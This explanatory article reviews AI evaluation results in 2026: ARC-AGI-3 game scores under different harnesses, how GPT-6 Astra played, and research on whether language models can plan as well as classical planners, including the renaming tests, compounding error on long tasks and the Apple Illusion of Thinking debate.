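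ARC Prize does not accept results on the public games as evidence of general ability. Anyone can study those games while building a harness, and the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human games. To test how well harnesses carry over to new games, the foundation had researchers develop them on three public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored zero on bp35 with and without it.

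The tr87 result shows that the model could read the screen and play through the official interface, so neither was the obstacle. The bp35 result shows that a harness that works well in one game may be useless in another. bp35 is also one of the hardest public games for people, so it may have been too hard for the model even with the harness.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of setup. It calls the official one the Standard harness and the other the Provider Adapter, because it uses the memory features that a model's provider designed. For Astra, these were the same two features that OpenAI had tried in July. ARC Prize ran the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

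| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points. With the adapter, all six results were within 3.2 points of each other, which is less than two games' worth of credit in a set of 55. Some of that spread may be chance, especially since the best score came at high effort rather than maximum. A likely reason for the difference is that a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again on every move, which takes more reasoning each time than building on what it has already worked out.

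In one standard result that breaks the pattern, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this, but the harness may be responsible, because it keeps only the model's visible reply from one turn to the next. A model with private reasoning switched off may do more of its thinking in that reply. If so, a little private reasoning could lower the score by moving useful thinking to where the harness doesn't keep it.

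Astra also used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter, counting only the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses. This comparison covers both public and semi-private games.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

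That is still a very large change in two months, and better memory features cannot explain it. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder semi-private games without those features, well above the 38.3% Sol had scored on the easier public games with them. Astra was much better at learning the games, and the adapter then made up most of its remaining shortfall.

### Which harness gives the fairer score?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common interface for every company's models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. If each company could use its own software, the leaderboard would partly measure how much engineering each had done. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, which provides all the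 information needed.

OpenAI replies that no harness is neutral. Its models are trained to retain their private reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Discarding that reasoning tests the models under conditions that customers seldom meet. It may also affect some companies' models more than others, so using the same software does not guarantee equal treatment. The Decoder describes a related dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface without these features.

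momom2 compares the ban on harnesses to forbidding a model to write out intermediate steps on the first ARC puzzles. The technical paper itself gives that technique as an example of an idea that began as outside software and later became part of models. It predicts that the best ideas from harness research will follow the same path.

The evidence from tr87 and bp35 supports ARC Prize's objection to harnesses built for particular games, but the objection does not apply to general memory settings. OpenAI designed those settings for all long tasks, and they helped Astra on games that the public had never seen. According to the blog Noqta, Chollet also rejects software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts "general-purpose API settings available to all API users".

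The adapter is probably better for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and the standard harness takes most of that ability away from models. The standard harness is useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well a model decides what to write down when it will have only its notes later. ARC Prize has published both scores, labelled separately, since September.

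The choice can change which model is ahead:

| Model | Month tested (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, while Faisal gives 81.2% in an article on ARC Prize's December results. Either figure puts it clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first and was the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

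All four adapter scores are within 2.5 points of each other and close to the maximum, so that version of the test is saturated for the leading models. The standard version still separates them by up to 30 points, but it partly measures how well they keep notes, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is better at working out rules.

Smaller models remain far behind on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% respectively. ARC Prize may have tested these models only with the standard harness, but the leading models still scored between 50% and about 80% with it. Success on the static puzzles therefore does not mean that a model can gather its own evidence and act on it.

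### The offline contest

The 2026 offline contest had a separate track in which agents played the private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%. Nobody won that prize. Tufa Labs, the runner-up on the grid puzzles, came first in the track with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in June with a system called The Duck. ARC Prize describes it as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. It can view the screen as an image or as text and zoom in on parts of it. Like the standard harness, it deletes its oldest messages when it runs out of space. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the results worse, and that most of its gains came from better models and from using images.

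In Frieder's entry, each agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. It can reopen these files after earlier parts of the history have disappeared. The system does not train the model on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in those files or the model's current context. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours.

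These scores are close to those of the leading commercial models on the standard harness, although the open models are weaker. The teams built their agents specially for ARC-AGI-3, so the results provide less evidence of general ability than a commercial model's score does. But they show that a model running on a single graphics card can learn many unfamiliar games if it has a good way to store what it finds out.

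### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra's notes from the standard harness show how it turned a game into rules it could use. In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Astra referred to each mechanism by its colour number and wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It listed the controls' screen coordinates in the same way. In another game, it recorded on a single line the turn number, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

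ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's more precise and compact. The early models had often identified what an action did without connecting it to a goal. Each step in Astra's plans makes that connection by naming an object, a change to it and the intended result.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. Astra built a different set of tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a path. It then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, followed by one to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code or even a scratch pad.

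In the adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because it thought a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration. Systems that search by brute force still need far more exploration, but leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

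A model that uses half as many actions as people has a ratio of 2, which is above the cap of 1.15, so using even fewer actions would not raise a later model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so it may or may not have improved on GPT-6 Astra by more than the scores show.

The action count also favours players who think for a long time before each move. Human testers had 90 minutes for about nine games and received $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they took, so they had good reason to press a button and see what happened rather than think first. OpenAI says that models do not know how they will be scored either, but a model at maximum effort can do far more reasoning between moves. Astra learned efficiently in the sense that it needed less experience of each game than people did. However, its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly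 $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### What the result does not prove

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says that Astra matched and surpassed people on ARC Prize's measure of action efficiency, but it does not claim that the model is AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

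The foundation's main reason is that the games are narrow. They have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Many real tasks have none of these properties. A person starting a new job must deal with colleagues who change their minds, and may never find out whether a decision was the best one. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence of how well a model would handle situations like that.

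The technical paper warns that a company could generate large numbers of similar games and train a model on them, which would raise the model's score without making it better at anything else. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two sets of grid puzzles, whether or not companies intended it. Its analysis of Astra does not establish how much the model had practiced on similar games.

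Such practice would not have given Astra the rules of the semi-private games, which differ from the public ones by design. Astra still had to work out each game's controls and goal during play, and it did so on nearly every level. It remains uncertain how well it would do in an unfamiliar setting that does not look like a turn-based puzzle on a coloured grid.

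## Can language models plan as well as planning programs?

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to discover the rules before making a plan. Classical planning, one of the oldest branches of AI research, leaves out the discovery. The solver receives every rule and every relevant fact at the start, each action has a certain result, and the only work left is to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A planning task has three parts:

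- an initial state, which lists the facts that are true at the start
- a set of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true before the action) and effects (facts the action makes true or false)
- a goal, which lists the facts that must be true at the end

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a valid plan using a function γ that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. γ is undefined if the action's preconditions do not hold in that state. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*_T is valid if γ(*s*_(t−1), *a*_t) is defined at every step *t* and the final state *s*_T satisfies the goal.

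### Three blocks in PDDL

Suppose block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which the action of taking one block off another looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
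               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two blocks. The action is legal if *x* is on *y*, nothing is on top of *x* and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds *x*, *y* is clear, and the three facts marked "not" are no longer true.

To check a plan, a validator keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. At each step it looks up the action's preconditions in the list, then updates the list with the effects:

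| Step | Action | Facts the validator must find | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | put-down C | hand holds C | C is on the table and clear |
| 3 | pick-up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | hand holds B |
| 4 | stack B C | hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear |
| 5 | pick-up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | hand holds A |
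| 6 | stack A B | hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B |

Both goal facts are now on the list, so the plan is valid. A plan that began with "pick-up A" would fail at once, because C is still on top of A. The usual validator is a program called VAL.

A valid plan can be longer than necessary. A solver that puts A on B first, because that goal comes first in the list, can no longer move B. It has to take A off again, so its finished plan has ten actions. The shortest plan has six, because all three blocks must move and each move takes two actions. Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly and use it to show that a solver cannot always deal with goals one at a time.

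Finding any valid plan in Blocksworld is easy in principle, because a solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large task. Most comparisons between models and planning programs accept any valid plan.

### How a planning program works

A classical planner reads the PDDL and searches from the initial state. It works out which states the legal actions lead to, then continues from the most promising one until it reaches the goal. Three blocks on a table have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten have about 59 million, so the planner needs a way to estimate how far each state is from the goal. A common method is to solve a simplified version of the task in which actions never make any fact false.

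The planner treats every name as an arbitrary label, so the obfuscated problems in Valmeekam and colleagues' PlanBench are no harder for it than the originals.

### The argument that models only retrieved plans

PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld uses "craves" to mean that one block is on another and "attack" to mean picking up a block. Unstacking becomes "feast", and one can feast C from A if C craves A and the facts "Province C" and "Harmony" hold.

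Early models failed on almost all of the renamed problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested ten models from four companies on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B did best on the plain version, solving 62.6%, but it solved only 0.8% of the renamed problems when the prompt included no solved example. No model reached 5% on the renamed version, even with a solved example in the prompt.

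The researchers argued from results like these that language models did not plan, since a solver that works from the rules should do about equally well on both versions. Models are also good at translation, so a model that could combine its skills should be able to turn "feast" back into "unstack" and solve the problem as usual. But even when the prompt supplied the translation, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. They concluded that the models' plans came from "approximate retrieval" of similar text in their training data, and that the unfamiliar names had made this retrieval useless.

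OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, changed the picture. These are its results when the prompt included no solved example:

| Test | Problems | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with random strings as names | 600 | 37.3% |
| larger Blocksworld problems, ordinary names | 110 | 23.6% |

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all the problems in the first three rows. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), the planner took 0.12 seconds per problem on average, while o1-preview took between 40 and 111 seconds.

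The researchers had generated the random strings in case the Mystery names had leaked into training data. No training text could therefore have matched those problems word for word, yet o1-preview solved more than a third of them. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that this was a real change and described o1 as an "approximate reasoner", but they objected to its cost, its poor results on larger problems and the lack of any guarantee that its plans were correct.

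### What a drop after renaming shows

The retrieval argument is convincing when a score falls to almost zero, because a model that can solve nothing without familiar names probably has no method other than retrieval. The argument is much weaker when the score falls from 98% to 53%. A person would also make more mistakes with unfamiliar names, and nobody would conclude that the person cannot plan. Renaming does not affect a classical planner because of how its programmers built it, so requiring a model to be equally unaffected is stricter than requiring it to plan.

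Accuracy also depends on which replacement names are used. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the open reasoning model QwQ-32B 300 four-block puzzles with 15 sets of replacement names. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, compared with 96% for the ordinary names. In the sets with the lowest accuracy, the names formed a coherent story of their own, for example about planting and harvesting. With random strings, the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Random strings therefore do not guarantee that a model is working without its memory of the original puzzle.

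With the other sets of names, Kharlapenko and colleagues saw no sign that the model recognised Blocksworld. They recorded the model's internal activity whenever it wrote the name of an action. As the reasoning went on, the activity for names that stood for the same action in different versions became more alike, whatever the words normally meant. To test whether this helped, they took activity from late in successful attempts and inserted it early in new ones. On one set of names, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. This is good evidence that the model was working out what each word meant in the puzzle and using that meaning, although it comes from one medium-sized model and very small puzzles.

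A November 2026 study supports the sceptics. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent the most confusing names it could. It earned a reward whenever a reasoning model failed on the renamed task, and a solver checked that every task still had a solution. These are the success rates on Blocksworld for a single answer without feedback:

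| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89% | 92% |
| random English words | 56% | 44% |
| chosen by the untrained model | 55% | 72% |
| chosen by the trained model | 33% | 40% |

When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the confusing names back into sensible ones, it got most of them right and then solved most of the translated tasks. GPT-4 had gained little from a translation in 2024, so the 2025 models had a different weakness. They could understand the renamed rules and could plan, but often failed when they had to do both at once. Feedback also helped DeepSeek-R1, which solved 76% of the tasks with the most confusing names when it had up to three attempts and a validator's comments after each failure.

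This weakness matters to anyone who wants a model to plan with cryptic product codes or database fields. But the researchers chose the names specifically to cause failure, and both models date from 2025, so we can infer little about how newer models handle names that weren't chosen to confuse them.

### Models against planners on competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues compared models with planning programs on much larger tasks. They used eight domains, or types of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in total, with sizes that followed the competition's settings. Because the tasks were new, it was unlikely that any model had seen the solutions.

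Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools, so it could not run a planner or write a search program. VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners served as baselines, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the strongest planner solved 234. If the results are independent, this difference is about 0.9 standard errors, so it is better described as a tie than a win. A tie is still a large change from 2023, when GPT-4 solved a third of problems with at most five blocks.

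The study's first version, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, gives results by domain for OpenAI's GPT-5 and the planner LAMA, which it ran only until LAMA found a first plan:

| Domain | Job | Largest task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange towers | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 |
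| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | carry passengers in a lift | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | collect samples and take images | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked places | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | deliver packages | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
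| **Total** | | | **204** | **205** | **152** |

The totals are almost equal, but GPT-5 trailed the planner in five of the eight domains. It made up for this with a lead of 50 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner. Both domains have a simple strategy that works for tasks of any size. In Spanner, the worker only has to pick up every spanner on the way to the nuts.

A general planner can miss this strategy because of how it estimates distances. In the simplified task that LAMA uses for its estimates, a spanner never wears out, so one seems enough for all the nuts. The estimates therefore show no benefit from collecting the others before the worker reaches the gate, and the worker cannot walk back for them. A person who reads the rules sees the problem immediately, and GPT-5 evidently found the strategy too, since it solved all 45 tasks.

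### Rovers and Sokoban

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 more tasks than GPT-5 overall, but only two more in Rovers and no more in Sokoban. It solved 16 Rovers tasks, while a planner solved 34. It solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while the best planner solved 22.

Rovers and Sokoban offer fewer shortcuts. In Rovers, the solver has to coordinate up to 29 vehicles as they collect samples, take images and send data home, and a single forgotten detail makes the plan invalid. In Sokoban, the worker can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the task impossible. The solver has to look ahead and compare many alternatives, which search programs do well. *SokoBench* (2026) found that models had trouble even with simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution took more than about 25 moves.

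The table gives the sizes of the largest tasks set, and neither the models nor LAMA solved all of them. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) say in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that the models produced valid Blocksworld plans of up to 1,194 steps, but in Corrêa and colleagues' table that is the length of LAMA's longest plan. The models did produce several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

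### Did the best model recognise the renamed domains?

Corrêa and colleagues ran all the tasks again with random strings in place of every name:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | −9 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −14 |
| strongest planner | 234 | 234 | 0 |

With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks than before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still came within three tasks of the strongest planner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

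Recognising familiar domains probably does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell so little. The model recognised four of the eight domains from their rules alone, as QwQ-32B had recognised Blocksworld. If it had depended on recognition, it should have done much worse in the other four, but it lost seven tasks overall in each group.

This check can miss cases where a model makes use of a familiar kind of problem without naming it in its reasoning. The losses are also net totals, which can hide larger changes in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of nine, for example, includes 14 fewer tasks solved in Miconic and 13 fewer in Childsnack, but seven more in Blocksworld and nine more in Spanner. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the models had only one attempt per task.

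The models cannot have copied plans for these particular tasks, because nobody had published any. They may have learned general strategies for the domains, since planning researchers have used most of these domains for many years. Applying a known strategy to a new task with hundreds of objects still requires a model to track the state correctly through the whole plan, which is planning by the usual definition. Success on these tasks is weaker evidence that a model could find a good strategy for a type of problem that nobody has written about.

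### Shortest plans

Bohnet and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds shortest plans as well as valid ones. They built Blocksworld tasks in which a solver must dig certain blocks out of separate towers and stack them into a new one. The length of the shortest plan follows from a formula:

shortest length = 2 × (blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

One of their smaller tasks has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked above block 3 and three above block 16. The shortest plan moves those ten blocks and then block 3, and each move takes two steps, for a total of 22.

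Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. The planning program LAMA began to fail at about 25 goal blocks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro also found shortest plans when the researchers rewrote the puzzle as an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, though it began to fail on smaller tasks than in the original version.

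The comparison favors the model in two ways. The planners had 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' study. The tasks also split into independent parts, one for each tower, so a short program written for them could solve any task instantly by following the formula's logic. A general planner does not use this structure and searches through all the combinations. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of the moves mattered more, the model found a shortest plan for only 10% of the tasks, and its valid plans were usually 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

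The paper's own figures also contradict its claim that the model's valid plans for the standard tasks are always optimal. Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of one standard set but found a shortest plan for only 21%. The model's ability to exploit a simple structure is impressive, but these results do not show that it reliably finds shortest plans.

### The sceptics' current position

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of PlanBench, was the best-known critic of claims that language models can plan. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), he and his co-authors credit reasoning models with leading recent advances in planning, and now dispute how people explain that success.

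Kambhampati and colleagues point to how developers train these models. The model attempts a large number of generated problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts that ended in correct answers more likely. They describe this as building the verifier's signal into the model. Because the training doesn't check the steps in between, they argue that users should not treat the written reasoning as a reliable account of how the model found its answer.

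Bohnet and colleagues rely on such an account. They found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and that summaries of its reasoning listed, in order, the blocks to remove. They infer that the model works through the plan step by step. The regular token count makes this plausible, but the summaries leave out much of the original text, and Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating the length of the reasoning as a measure of effort. The graph version of the task provides better evidence because its results depend only on whether the plans work.

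If the description of the training is right, PDDL tasks are close to ideal for it, because a program can generate any number of them and check every answer. Models may therefore plan better in PDDL than in areas where no program can check whether a plan is good. Models also did less well on other planning tests. In *ACPBench Hard* (2026), for example, most models scored below 65% on questions about single steps of planning.

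### Cost and guarantees

LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. They spent about $100 on GPT-5, or roughly 14 cents per task if that covers both versions of the 360 tasks. This is less than the 42 cents per problem that o1-preview cost in 2024 on far smaller problems, but a classical planner costs almost nothing to run.

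Planning researchers call a planner sound if it returns only valid plans and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists. A language model on its own is neither. Adding a validator easily makes the system sound, because the system can then reject every invalid plan. Completeness is less useful in practice than the definition suggests, since even the strongest planner failed on 126 of the 360 tasks, for reasons such as running out of time or memory.

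The missing guarantee matters more when no plan exists. A complete planner can in principle prove that there is no plan by exhausting the possibilities. A company might want such a proof to show that an attacker has no route into its network. A validator can't provide this proof, because it only checks plans and there is none to check. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld tasks, and it identified 27 of them as impossible. For 54 others it produced a full plan, which had to be wrong.

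Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026, when their systems recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. Their best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write out a whole plan, but at most 40% when it had to act step by step and one illegal action ended the attempt. A system acting step by step could have requested the full description, made a plan and then carried it out, so acting should not have been harder. But most systems acted without first checking the current state. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and already old model, so these figures probably understate what the leading models can do.

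Language models can also help planners instead of replacing them, for example by translating a plain-language problem into PDDL for a planner to solve. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always produced usable files in most classical settings. The files matched the original problem less consistently, and when a file doesn't match, the planner can return a valid plan that doesn't solve the original problem.

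Another approach is to have the model write a planning program for one domain. In *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote and repeatedly improved such programs in Python. The programs scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, compared with 0.93 for leading planners and 0.64 when a model wrote out its reasoning and planned directly. Each program cost $1.82 on average to develop and then solved a task in about half a second. Planning directly with GPT-5 costs 14 cents per task, so a program would pay for itself after 13 tasks. Direct planning therefore makes most sense for problems that come up only a few times or that nobody has yet formalized.

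## What happens when plans get longer or constraints pile up?

One illegal step invalidates a whole plan, so an error rate that hardly matters in short plans can make most long ones fail. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never repairs them. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, a 1,000-step plan has about the same chance of success.

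Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to give the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of short questions can hide progress. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had drawn the opposite lesson from similar assumptions, that models which write one word fragment after another are "doomed".

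The formula underestimates the chance of success when a model can notice and correct its errors. If a model with 99% accuracy per step catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Some mistakes do no harm, like GPT-4's detour in Blocksworld, while others can't be undone, like pushing a Sokoban box into a corner. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because each step may be harder to get right in a long task.

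### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a long argument about how models fail on longer tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
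- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking problem from PlanBench with more blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks, but the models began to fail with seven or eight.

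The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got larger, then less as their accuracy collapsed, even though they were well below their output limits. This pattern was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far such reasoning can scale.

Compounding error can produce a collapse like this without any change in ability. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success:

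| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, because the models made more mistakes per move when the puzzle was larger. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of the attempts had failed by then at a constant error rate, only about 60% of attempts at the five-disk puzzle would have succeeded, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got through more than 100 moves with ten.

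### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

In a reply published within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. Lawsen ran the experiments and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Lawsen's first objection was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks but not 13. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12 from their revised paper. But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models chose to stop early, since one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some incomplete answers and perhaps the shorter reasoning,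 but not a wrong move at step 40.

He was right that some of the river crossings were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for four or more people can take any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat for *k* people can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. Apple had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the models scored zero on puzzles that had no solution.

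Shojaee and colleagues then limited the puzzle to five pairs, and their main result still held. The models failed even with three pairs and a boat for two. That version can be solved in 11 crossings, and the models made their first error at about the fourth. Compounding error is a poor explanation for failure in so short a plan. The researchers suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training, whereas solutions to Tower of Hanoi are common online.

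Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is a textbook exercise, so writing it does not test whether a model can reason through the steps. Both points are reasonable. The programs show that the models knew the method, so their failure on Tower of Hanoi was in carrying it out. Letting a model run code can avoid that failure, but only when the model knows a method it can program.

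Apple's follow-up supports this reading of Tower of Hanoi, because accuracy did not improve when the prompt included the algorithm. The same experiment on Checker Jumping is less informative, since the algorithm was a blind search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, which gave the models little help.

Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 with its random choice of words switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed on every puzzle. This suggests that the failures were not just due to unlucky word choices in a long output.

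### Carrying out a plan that is already given

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is paired with 7 and "chair" with −12, the correct totals after those two words are 7 and −5.

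Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning they soon made mistakes. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task needs no knowledge beyond the list.

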